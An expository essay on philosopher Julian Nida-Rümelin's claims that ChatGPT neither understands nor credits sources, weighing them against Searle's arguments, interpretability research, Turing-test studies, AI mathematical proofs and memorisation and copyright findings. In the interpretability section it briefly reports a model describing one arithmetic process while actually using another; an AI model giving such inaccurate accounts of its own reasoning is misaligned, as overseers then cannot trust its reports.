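# Julian Nida-Rümelin on ChatGPT and large language models

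## Who Nida-Rümelin is and where he has spoken about ChatGPT

Julian Nida-Rümelin, born in Munich in 1954, is a German philosopher and former politician. He studied philosophy, physics, mathematics and political science, and held the chair of philosophy and political theory at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich until 2020. From January 2001 to October 2002 he was minister of state for culture under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Since 2018 he has been a director of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), part of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, and bidt's *Board of Directors* page lists him as a member. From 2020 to 2024 he was vice chair of the German Ethics Council, which advises on ethical questions raised by research and technology, according to a biographical note from a Munich theatre, Münchner Kammerspiele's *Julian Nida-Rümelin*.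 Some online biographies still give him that title, but on 15 November 2024 the German Ethics Council (2024) met with a new membership that did not include him. He was also the founding rector of Humanistische Hochschule Berlin, a university of about 250 students. He stepped down as rector on 1 October 2026 but plans to teach there for at least two more years, as he announced in idw's press release *Prof. Dr. Ralf Schöppner wird neuer Rektor der Humanistischen Hochschule Berlin*.

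Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Nida-Rümelin has commented on it in a newspaper, in interviews, on radio and in a book. He holds that such systems produce text without understanding it, that they are tools and not persons, and that people should use them in ways that strengthen their own ability to think and act. Most of these comments are short. He made several with a co-author or an interview partner, and the English versions are mostly bidt's translations, so quotations need careful attribution.

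### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They first collect a corpus, a very large body of text from websites, books and other sources, and split it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model takes in a passage and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token slightly more probable next time.

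The usual measure of error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so it is large when the model all but rules out the correct token. Training lowers the average error over the whole corpus. Nobody enters grammar rules or facts by hand, so the model captures them only where they help with prediction.

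The finished model uses the same calculation to write. If the text so far is "She opened the letter and began to", the model might give "read" a probability of 0.62, "cry" 0.17, "laugh" 0.06 and "tremble" 0.03, and spread the remaining 0.12 over all other tokens (these figures are invented). The software picks one token, usually partly at random, which is why the same question can get different answers. It adds the token to the text, and the model calculates again. A full stop is likely to come next after "cry", for example, and "it" or "aloud" after "read".

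A German text on AI, *KI genauso anders wie wir* (2025), describes this loop and calls it almost magical that so simple a rule produces answers that people find sensible. It also gives an example of how much the answer depends on the earlier text. Someone photographs the front of a menu and asks ChatGPT where they are, and ChatGPT answers that they are in a tapas bar. If the same person has asked earlier in the chat about sights in Chemnitz, a city in Saxony, ChatGPT correctly guesses which tapas bar it is, because it calculates from the whole conversation and not just the last question.

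Learning to predict the corpus is only the first stage of training. After this stage, a model continues texts but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Human workers, many of them badly paid, compare and grade its answers. Developers use these judgments to train a second program that scores answers, then adjust the language model's parameters to favour answers with high scores. For newer models, developers add exercises in mathematics and programming whose results a computer can check. The model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities now depend on what graders and automatic checks have rewarded as well as on what is common in the corpus.

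When a chatbot has web search, the software around the model sends a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the conversation, so the answer can include recent facts and links to sources. In 2023 the widely used free version of ChatGPT still relied on data that ended in 2021. Nida-Rümelin formed his public view of chatbots in that period, and his complaint that they name no sources fits the ChatGPT of that time better than a chatbot with search.

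### Digital humanism before ChatGPT

Nida-Rümelin uses the term "digital humanism" for the view that digital technology should serve human judgement and responsibility, and that machines are tools and not persons. He set out this view in *Digitaler Humanismus*, a book he wrote with Nathalie Weidenfeld, which the Munich publisher Piper brought out in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

The Parmenides Foundation's *Parmenides Center for Digital Humanism*, which cites the 2018 edition, briefly states the position as it stood in that book. It sets digital humanism against what it calls mainstream Silicon Valley ideology and rejects two ideas in particular. One is transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond the limits of human nature. The other is that software agents could be "e-persons" who bear responsibility, with the humans who build them in the role of gods creating individuals.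 Digital humanism instead puts human agency and authorship at the centre. It is not hostile to digital technology as such, and holds that people should use digital tools to reach human goals in business, education and democracy. It also calls for a European path of digitisation that respects autonomy and dignity and limits how far everything becomes a commodity.

Nida-Rümelin developed the underlying philosophy earlier, in books on practical reason (2001), freedom (2005) and responsibility (2011). There he treated the three as aspects of a single human capacity, that of being affected by reasons. His essay *What is digital humanism*, which bidt published in 2024, gives this capacity the same central place. In it he argues that humanist thinking in all periods trusts people's ability to reason, and he traces that thinking from Socrates through Kant to the educational reforms that began in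 Prussia in the 19th century. In his view, human beings weigh reasons, which affect their beliefs, actions and emotional attitudes, and this sets them apart from other creatures, with whom they share feelings such as fear and sensations such as pain. By "human authorship" he means that people can shape their own lives in this way and answer for what they do.

Nida-Rümelin applied his existing theory of what persons are to ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to dismiss his view as a hasty reaction to a fashionable product. But he did not reach that view by studying language models, so whether the theory fits them needs checking.

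In a 2023 interview with bidt, Nida-Rümelin called himself the originator of the term "digital humanism" and added that its connotations often shift as it spreads. Others use the term in their own way, including the computer science faculty of the Vienna University of Technology, which started a manifesto on digital humanism in 2019. In March 2023 the Vienna group published its own statement on ChatGPT, which should not be taken for Nida-Rümelin's. Initiative Digitaler Humanismus' *ChatGPT* (2023) welcomes the release as a chance to explain to the public and to politicians what such tools are and how they work.

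An open-access English translation of the book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's *Digital Humanism* (2022), came out in the year ChatGPT appeared but translates the German text of 2018. A Spanish translation from Colombia, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's *Humanismo digital* (2026), is also based on the 2018 text. Neither was written in response to ChatGPT, but both are good evidence of what he thought about AI before chatbots became a mass product.

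### His statements on ChatGPT, in order

The earliest piece is probably a guest article that Nida-Rümelin wrote with Dorothea Winter for the national daily WELT. bidt translates its title as "AI can write like Shakespeare, but it only copies". Winter was then a research assistant at Humanistische Hochschule Berlin, where Nida-Rümelin was rector. According to bidt's *Dorothea Winter M. A*, she has also worked in the ethics team of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and wrote a chapter with him in 2023, "Humanism and Enlightenment". In the article, they describe chatbots as plagiarism machines and warn of one-sided and biased answers, but accept them as useful tools in education and in decisions that call for quick orientation.

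The WELT article is paywalled, and only a summary by bidt is freely available. The summary includes several quotations but no date. The article must be later than November 2022 and is most likely from 2023. The quotations are joint statements, so they don't show which phrases are his and which are Winter's. The English also calls for some caution, because the summary describes ChatGPT as a "speech synthesis system" and uses "framerate" where the sense requires "frame". An argument that depends on the exact wording of these quotations would need the German.

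Nida-Rümelin claimed the term in *Digital Humanism*, a bidt interview with him and Klaus Staudacher, who works with him on the subject at the institute. The interview is also undated, but it took place after 26 April 2023, because he quotes from a speech that the Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, gave that day. The full text is free to read and identifies each speaker. Asked whether machines can bear responsibility, Nida-Rümelin answers, "We do not create persons; machines are our tools", and then denies in one sentence that ChatGPT understands anything.

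Staudacher answers the question of whether machines decide, and says they do not. He is more guarded about the future than Nida-Rümelin. He speaks of abilities that AI does not have "at least not today", and his conclusion depends on AI continuing to rest on algorithms. Nida-Rümelin did not voice these reservations in the interview. The two men were presenting a bidt project to build a European network for digital humanism, and Nida-Rümelin cited Blume's promise that Bavaria would take up the theme. The interview promotes a programme, and the detailed defence of it is in academic work, such as the chapter "Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism" that he and Staudacher wrote for an open-access textbook.

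In October 2023 Piper republished the 2018 book in paperback as Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's *Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2023), which means "What can and may artificial intelligence do?". The old title survives in the subtitle, a plea for digital humanism. The library record describes the 271-page volume as an updated and expanded edition, and bidt lists it as an altered version of the 2018 book. In his 2024 essay, Nida-Rümelin cites the 2023 edition when he writes about people who treat ChatGPT as a knowledgeable and benevolent adviser. He cites the English translation of the older text for the wider charge of animism, that people give a soul to inanimate objects. This suggests that the general argument was already in place and ChatGPT became a new case of it. The paperback is sold in German, and the free English edition does not replace it because it translates the older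 text.

One of two items from 2024 is an interview, *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), which the speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau published on 2 May. The public page gives the questions and two short quotations from it. One quotation uses ChatGPT as an example of the immense effects that technical innovations sometimes have, and the other repeats the plagiarism charge. One question is whether the world needs a moratorium on AI until all ethical questions are settled. His answer is not on the page, and it would be wrong to guess it from his other views.

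The bidt essay, whose web references he last checked on 8 May 2024, is the best single source for his position, since he wrote it alone and anyone can read it in full. It is only partly about chatbots. Nida-Rümelin sees a double challenge in the digital transformation. People attribute agency to software, as if ChatGPT really understood their questions, which he calls AI animism. They may also come to see themselves as digital machines, and he argues that they would then no longer see themselves as capable of open-ended deliberation and personal responsibility. The English again has small faults (a sentence appears twice in slightly different forms, and a footnote dates an Ethics Council report on humans and machines to 1923 instead of 2023), but the line of thought is clear. The Ethics Council report is a collective document from his time as vice chair, so, like the Vienna group's, it doesn't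 count as his personal statement.

On 3 April 2025 the Bavarian radio station Bayern 2 released an episode of its podcast "Echt und ehrlich! Reden übers Leben", in which Nida-Rümelin talked with the systems engineer Jasvin Bhasin and the host, Sybille Giel. The recording is in the ARD Audiothek, the online audio library of German public broadcasting. bidt's *Julian Nida-Rümelin in Bayern 2 discussion on dealing with digital transformation* gives a written summary with one quotation. In it, he advises users to weigh things up critically and says they can check several language models against each other to get a hint of what is right and wrong. He adds that the models do not offer the world's collective knowledge. His tone is slightly more practical and less cautionary than in the WELT article, though one quotation from a whole conversation is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

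In 2026 he was in the media discussing politics. In July he spoke with the sociologist Ueli Mäder about the resilience of liberal democracy (Schwarzwälder Bote, *Stimmen-Festival Lörrach*, 2026), and in September he spoke on national radio about how other parties should deal with the far-right AfD (Deutschlandfunk, *Philosoph Nida-Rümelin*, 2026). His latest dated remarks on language models appear to be from April 2025, and they concern the chatbots of that spring, not the much stronger systems of late 2026.

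## Why he says language models do not understand

In his 2023 interview with bidt, Nida-Rümelin said that ChatGPT doesn't understand anything, and that machines reproduce concepts from the data people give them without grasping what the concepts mean. He gave his reasons in an essay, *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*. Its newest reference dates from 2020, so he probably wrote it before ChatGPT existed and was writing about computers in general.

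In the essay he attacks two theses. Strong AI, in his usage, is the thesis that computer processes and human thought do not differ in kind. Weak AI is the thesis that computers could in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding. Only strong AI bears directly on whether ChatGPT understands, because a perfect simulation of understanding might still be only a simulation. Someone could therefore accept weak AI and still agree with him about ChatGPT. His case against strong AI is a serious philosophical position with well-known opponents. His case against weak AI is much poorer and has become less convincing since he made it.

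### The Chinese Room

He takes the first step of his argument from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He follows the rules and hands symbols back. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story and another questions, and that they read the symbols he returns as answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

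Searle directed his Chinese room argument at programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The argument also applies to language models, although nobody writes rulebooks for them like the ones those programs used. Someone with enough paper and time could do by hand the arithmetic that picks each next token, and would learn no Chinese by doing it. Nida-Rümelin adds that the room does not refer to objects, pursue aims with what it says or form expectations from what it hears, as a person who speaks Chinese does.

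Searle's critics most often answer that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know that the story was about a hamburger. Searle also complained that these critics assumed what they had to prove, since their only reason for saying the system understood was that it gave the right answers.

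The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a more careful version, the virtual mind reply. Suppose someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers reflect none of Searle's memories or beliefs. If they reflect anyone's, they reflect those of a second mind that the running program creates. We could not then infer from Searle's ignorance of Chinese that this second mind doesn't understand it, just as we can't infer that a person doesn't understand English because their individual neurons don't.

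The thought experiment shows that carrying out a program doesn't make the one who carries it out understand. To conclude that nothing understands, Searle has to assume that there is no second mind that does, and memorising the rules doesn't establish that. His critics have shown only that he hasn't ruled out a second mind, not that one exists. Nida-Rümelin calls the missing understanding "apparent" and discusses neither reply in the essay.

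### Syntax, behaviour and intention

According to Searle's Chinese Room argument, a computer handles syntax, the form and arrangement of signs, without semantics, their meaning. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued that even the syntax exists only for an observer. Physics describes voltages, and people decide to count them as ones and zeros. With a loose enough scheme for doing this, he said, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the program's structure. Nida-Rümelin adopts this argument in full and calls it "radical, simple, and accurate".

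The argument is open to challenge. Philosophers including Ned Block and David Chalmers answer that a wall is not a computer. If someone had pressed a different key, the computer would have gone into a different state, the one its program specifies, but nothing similar is true of the wall. This is a fact about the machine that does not depend on an observer. Searle granted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but held that syntax would still depend on an observer.

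The argument also fits badly with the first step. If a computer lacks even syntax, it is a physical system with very complicated causes and effects, and whether these can produce meaning is an open question. Physics doesn't describe meanings in brains either. Searle's answer was that brains have the causal powers to produce minds, which he took to be an empirical fact, and he readily called the brain a machine. Nida-Rümelin insists that human beings are not machines, so he would need a different answer. The newspaper article he wrote with Dorothea Winter avoids the problem. According to bidt's summary, they say that chatbots mostly get syntax right but have no semantics. This is Searle's simpler argument from 1980, and it is easier to defend.

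Third, he argues that behaviour does not define mental states. People at the dentist keep still even when they are in pain, and an imaginary "super-Spartan" who never flinches can be in severe pain. These examples count against behaviourism, the view that being in pain just is behaving in certain ways. But they only show that pain can occur without the behaviour. For his case against chatbots, he needs to show that the right behaviour can occur without understanding, and for that he has to go back to the Chinese Room.

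Most of his opponents are functionalists rather than behaviourists. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role inside a system. Pain, for example, is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that makes the sufferer want it to stop. A functionalist can accept the super-Spartan example, because the inner state is there even without the flinch. A functionalist can also agree that good answers alone don't prove understanding, because what matters is how the system produces them. Searle replied that a description of causal roles leaves out meaning, since the man in the room follows all the right steps without understanding the symbols. He compared a simulated mind to simulated weather, which makes nothing wet. Functionalists answer that some things, such as pumping, are what they are because of how a system is organised, so an artificial heart pumps real blood.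 They think understanding is also this kind of thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further problem with Searle's position. If a system without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, natural selection, which acts on behaviour, could not have favoured understanding, so it is hard to explain why understanding evolved.

In the 2018 book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue from intention. They follow the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to communicate is to intend a listener to recognise your intention. Someone can warn of a forest fire with puffs of smoke, even without an agreed code, if people far away work out that the smoke is deliberate. A sign saying "Bathing prohibited" works because an authority put it up, and it loses its force once that authority is gone. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that chatbots have algorithms instead of intentions,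 so chatbots "intend" nothing and only appear to communicate.

This account of conversation is attractive, and it explains why a reader may feel cheated on learning that a letter of sympathy came from a chatbot. But it begs the question as an argument against strong AI. A functionalist thinks a system could have intentions because of the algorithm it runs, so pointing to the algorithm does not show that the system lacks them.

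### What researchers have found inside a language model

Language models develop their own strategies during training, and Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, said its staff mostly do not understand them. In March 2025 its researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they traced how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at particular answers. They looked for internal features, which are patterns of activity associated with a recognisable idea, and drew graphs of which features influenced which.

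Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The researchers also tested whether such features affect the model's answers. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how they gave the model the prompt "the opposite of small is" and replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". The model's answer changed from "large" to "little".

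The model also planned ahead when it wrote verse, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*. After a line ending in "grab it", features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

These findings show that a language model does more than string together words that often occur side by side. Something in the model stands for Texas, at least in the sense that it is active when Texas is relevant and changing it changes the answer. A functionalist will count this as part of what understanding requires. But the evidence comes from one model on selected prompts, and the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

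As far as his published statements show, Nida-Rümelin has not responded to this work. He could argue from his essay that "Texas" is the researchers' label for a pattern of numbers, and that the model doesn't take the pattern to be about a place. That is fair, but the pattern affects the answer whether or not anyone labels it. He could also say that preparing a rhyme is not the same as intending something by a poem, since a chess program looks ahead too. The same paper also supports him with a finding, noted in *How a LLM thinks* by unpredictabletokens, that the model added two-digit numbers by one process but described another when asked. A model's statements about its own thinking are therefore poor evidence, whether it says that it understands or that it doesn't.

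His best reply may come from philosophers who agree with his conclusion but doubt the usual arguments for it. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, deny that models understand. But they say that the classic arguments, including Searle's, make it seem mysterious that a model that handles only form can produce new text that makes sense. They answer that human language use is full of patterns that people have built up in making sense of the world. A model can pick up these patterns from text and recombine them, and readers supply the rest of the meaning. Durt and Krämer, in *Introduction*, add that mere parroting would not explain apt answers to so many different prompts. Nida-Rümelin could accept all this and still deny that ChatGPT understands, but he would have to give up the clean split between syntax and semantics, because on this account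 the patterns themselves contain some meaning.

### Chatbots that pass for human

The 2018 book contains many remarks about what computers could not do. Weidenfeld chatted with two bots in 2017 and quickly recognized both as bots, one of them after it wrote, "I own a Tiguan. Her name is Akira." In a footnote about an annual contest in which judges try to tell bots from people, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that no chatbot had yet deceived the person it was chatting with for an extended period.

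That is out of date. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Five minutes is short, but one of Weidenfeld's chats had the same limit.

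The result does not affect his main thesis, which is compatible with any improvement in chatbots. Searle's room gives flawless answers from the start, and Nida-Rümelin says in the essay that a system can be functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker and still not understand Chinese.

But the book does not stick to that position. It says that translation programs can never be perfect because they do not understand language, and that the most natural interpretation of a chess computer's occasional blunders is that the computer has understood nothing. If failures are evidence that understanding is missing, then their disappearance must be some evidence that it is present. The book would be more consistent if it said that performance proves nothing either way and dropped these examples.

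Nida-Rümelin attributes the widespread belief that language models understand to AI animism. In the 2023 interview he compared the reaction to humanlike robots with the ancient belief that a lightning strike was a punishment from Zeus. In 2024 he gave a more sober example, the Australian science agency CSIRO, which had set out to make technology "empathetic". The warning is sensible, since people warmed to chatbots long before the programs were any good, but it isn't evidence that chatbots lack minds. People also attribute minds to each other, and they are right to, so the tendency alone can't show that they are wrong about chatbots.

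Nida-Rümelin doesn't need to refute weak AI to show that ChatGPT understands nothing. His worry about the opposite error, that people will come to see themselves as digital machines, helps explain why he attacks weak AI as well.

### His case against weak AI

Nida-Rümelin disagrees with Searle about weak AI. In 1980 Searle used the term to mean only that computers are a useful tool for studying the mind, and Nagl (2022) uses it in this sense when discussing digital humanism in *Digital Technology*. By 1990 Searle was using it for the thesis that computers can simulate brain and mental processes, which is close to Nida-Rümelin's usage. Searle thought computers could obviously simulate the brain in the way that they can simulate the weather. Nida-Rümelin thinks the thesis is false, and he argues from mathematical logic and from innovation.

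The argument from logic begins with first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Nida-Rümelin writes in the essay that it does not allow "algorithmic proof writing", and he gives Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 as the reason. This conflates two results. Gödel's theorem, in its usual modern form, applies to consistent formal systems that include basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. For each such system, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor refute. The result about first-order logic came from Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every formula, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation.

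Neither result stops a machine from writing proofs. Gödel had shown earlier that every valid formula of first-order logic has a proof. A computer can list all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a proof of the formula. If the formula is valid, the search will eventually succeed. If it isn't, the search may run for ever, and no general method can identify every such case in advance. In a footnote to the 2018 book, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld suggest that there are fairly easy proofs that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could produce step by step. That is wrong for proofs in a formal system of this kind.

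To draw a conclusion about the mind from logic, Nida-Rümelin relies on the Oxford philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 roughly as follows. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything I can prove. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. I can see that G is true, but F cannot prove it, so I am not F. The same argument applies to any other formal system, so no machine matches my mind.

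The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that I have not proved G. Writing Con(F) for the statement that F is consistent, what I have proved is

Con(F) → G

and F can prove that too. To get G on its own I must know that F is consistent. For a textbook system I may have good grounds to think so. For a system that captured all the mathematics I could ever do, I would have no such grounds, and people do contradict themselves. Gödel's second theorem says that F, if consistent, cannot prove Con(F). A person who was in fact equivalent to F would be in the same position, able to prove the conditional and unable to establish its first half. Gödel's work is therefore compatible with the human mind being a machine that cannot prove its own consistency. It doesn't show that the mind is one, either. Nida-Rümelin is cautious on one point here, and says he is agnostic about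 Roger Penrose's further claim that consciousness itself depends on incompleteness.

He also argues that if people were as deterministic as Turing machines, everything they will come to know could in principle be foreseen, and nothing would be a genuine innovation. Since there are genuine innovations, he finds it more plausible that weak AI is false. The weak point is the step from "determined" to "foreseeable". Turing's own work shows that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so there is no general shortcut for predicting what even a fully deterministic machine will do. A theorem can also follow from axioms known for centuries and still be new to everyone when somebody proves it.

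### The mathematical results of 2026

Computers have since produced such news. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. His point about brute force matters because the 2018 book attributes the strength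 of chess computers to the enormous number of positions they calculate.

In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

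These results seriously weaken his case against weak AI. He had said that logical and mathematical proofs to a large extent cannot rest on algorithms, but here algorithms found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. His argument from innovation is also weakened. If an innovation is something that nobody knew before, software has produced several. If it has to be something that nobody could have foreseen even in principle, Nida-Rümelin needs to give a reason to think that human discoveries meet that standard. Weak AI is a claim about all human thinking, including moral judgement and everyday deliberation, so success in mathematics doesn't prove it, but he drew his main evidence against it from mathematics.

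Whether the model understood what it proved is a separate question. A clerk could in principle work through the arithmetic that produced the Erdős disproof and finish with a correct proof without learning that it concerned points in a plane. Searle would say that the computer is in the clerk's position. A functionalist would want to know how the model found the construction and what its internal states represented along the way, and a correct proof doesn't show either.

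## The charge of plagiarism and the idea of human authorship

Nida-Rümelin also complains that the words a chatbot produces belong to other people. He and Dorothea Winter call chatbots "large, highly effective plagiarism machines without source citations" in their WELT article. According to bidt's summary, they mean that chatbots pick up phrases that occur in certain contexts and reproduce them. In the 2023 interview with bidt, he said that ChatGPT "pulls information from sources as a plagiarism machine".

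The charge of plagiarism combines three claims that need different evidence: that models store passages and repeat them, that they recombine phrases other people wrote, and that they give those people no credit.

The word "plagiarism" fits awkwardly with Nida-Rümelin's view that chatbots don't intend anything, because to plagiarise is to intentionally pass off someone else's work as one's own. The phrase "plagiarism machine" makes better sense if it means a machine that people use to plagiarise. The plagiarist is then the user, or the company that sells the service.

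### Do models store passages?

Researchers say a model has memorised a text if its parameters encode that particular text, and that they have extracted the text if they get the model to write it out. A match between the model's output and the text proves memorisation only if it is long enough. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

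The most detailed measurements on books come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books, half of them chosen at random, from a pirated collection that developers had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

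p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.9, p would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. In one such novel, p was below 10⁻¹³% for every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 2024 model, had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers got it to write out a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta.

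Shorter matches can occur without memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B had seen in training with similar passages that it had not. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of the others. It can't have memorised text it never saw, so about 24% of the matches in the passages it had seen (1.84 ÷ 7.54) reflect predictable wording.

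A much larger figure now in circulation is not good evidence for the plagiarism charge. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that the paper counted matches as short as five words, such as "two cups on the table", collected from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the text the model was supposed to recall. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it very plausible that leading models contain a lot of memorised text that nobody has discovered yet.

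### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court has accepted the storage claim for nine songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI after getting ChatGPT to reproduce lyrics with simple requests, such as one for the chorus of the pop hit "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The court held that the model contained the lyrics and that both storing them and showing them to users were acts of copying.

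OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words. The court rejected this defence, rightly, at least as a matter of logic. If the most likely next words are the chorus of "Atemlos", then the probabilities are one way of storing the chorus. The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* notes that the court thought it irrelevant that the model stores works as probability values rather than plain text.

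German law lets developers copy texts to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner objects. The court held that this exception covers compiling the training corpus but not memorisation in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its revenue from them and pay damages, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, when the same court also ruled largely for GEMA against the AI music company Suno, the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). Other courts may rule differently, since the Munich decision departed sharply from a British ruling only days earlier (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*).

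The ruling supports Nida-Rümelin only in part, because copyright infringement and plagiarism are different wrongs. Printing a recent song without permission infringes copyright even if the songwriter is named. Someone who passes off a Shakespeare sonnet as their own commits plagiarism but doesn't infringe copyright, because the sonnets are in the public domain.

### Do models recombine other people's phrases?

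Few users ask for song lyrics, so it matters more how much chatbots copy in ordinary answers. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post or a tutorial, and searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters. Such matches made up about 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The share was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing, and it averaged over 27% for encyclopedia entries.

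A fifty-character match can be an ordinary phrase that needs no citation, such as "is one of the most important things you can do for". Only about 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters. Still, people writing on the same kinds of task copied less than the chatbots, with a median of zero. The exception was film reviews, where the human average was above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised outright. The chatbots tested dated from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

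Later work on moral questions found less copying. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared the reasoning of OLMo 2 32B with its training data and found little word-for-word overlap in any of the languages tested.

New wording isn't the same as originality, however. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 judgments about expressions in human and AI-written texts. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, about 91% did not strike them as creative. Nida-Rümelin could fairly say that a chatbot may avoid copying and still have nothing of its own to contribute, but that is a different complaint from plagiarism.

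As a general description of chatbots, the recombination claim is trivial if the phrases are a few words long, since everyone who writes recombines such phrases, and false if they are whole sentences, since most chatbot output does not consist of existing sentences. The claim is also hard to reconcile with AI's new mathematical results, because nobody had written those proofs before.

### Do chatbots give credit?

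The claim about credit was the strongest part of the charge in 2023, but Nida-Rümelin's remark that ChatGPT "pulls information from sources" is misleading about why the credit is missing. A model without web search does not look up sources when it answers. Its parameters reflect an enormous number of texts at once, and the calculation that produces the next token does not keep track of which ones mattered. The missing credit is therefore not deliberate concealment, as it is when someone copies from a book and hides the title.

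*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the OLMo models with all of that model's training data, trillions of tokens, and shows documents containing the same words. This takes about 4.5 seconds on average. The tool needs access to the training data, which most companies keep secret, and a match shows only where the model may have learned a phrase.

Chatbots with web search can link to the pages they find, so "without source citations" is no longer true of chatbots in general. London Speaker Bureau still quoted Nida-Rümelin in May 2024 as speaking of "plagiarism machines without sources". Part of the complaint still holds, because a link may show where a fact came from while the wording comes uncredited from the model's parameters, and the linked page may not support the sentence.

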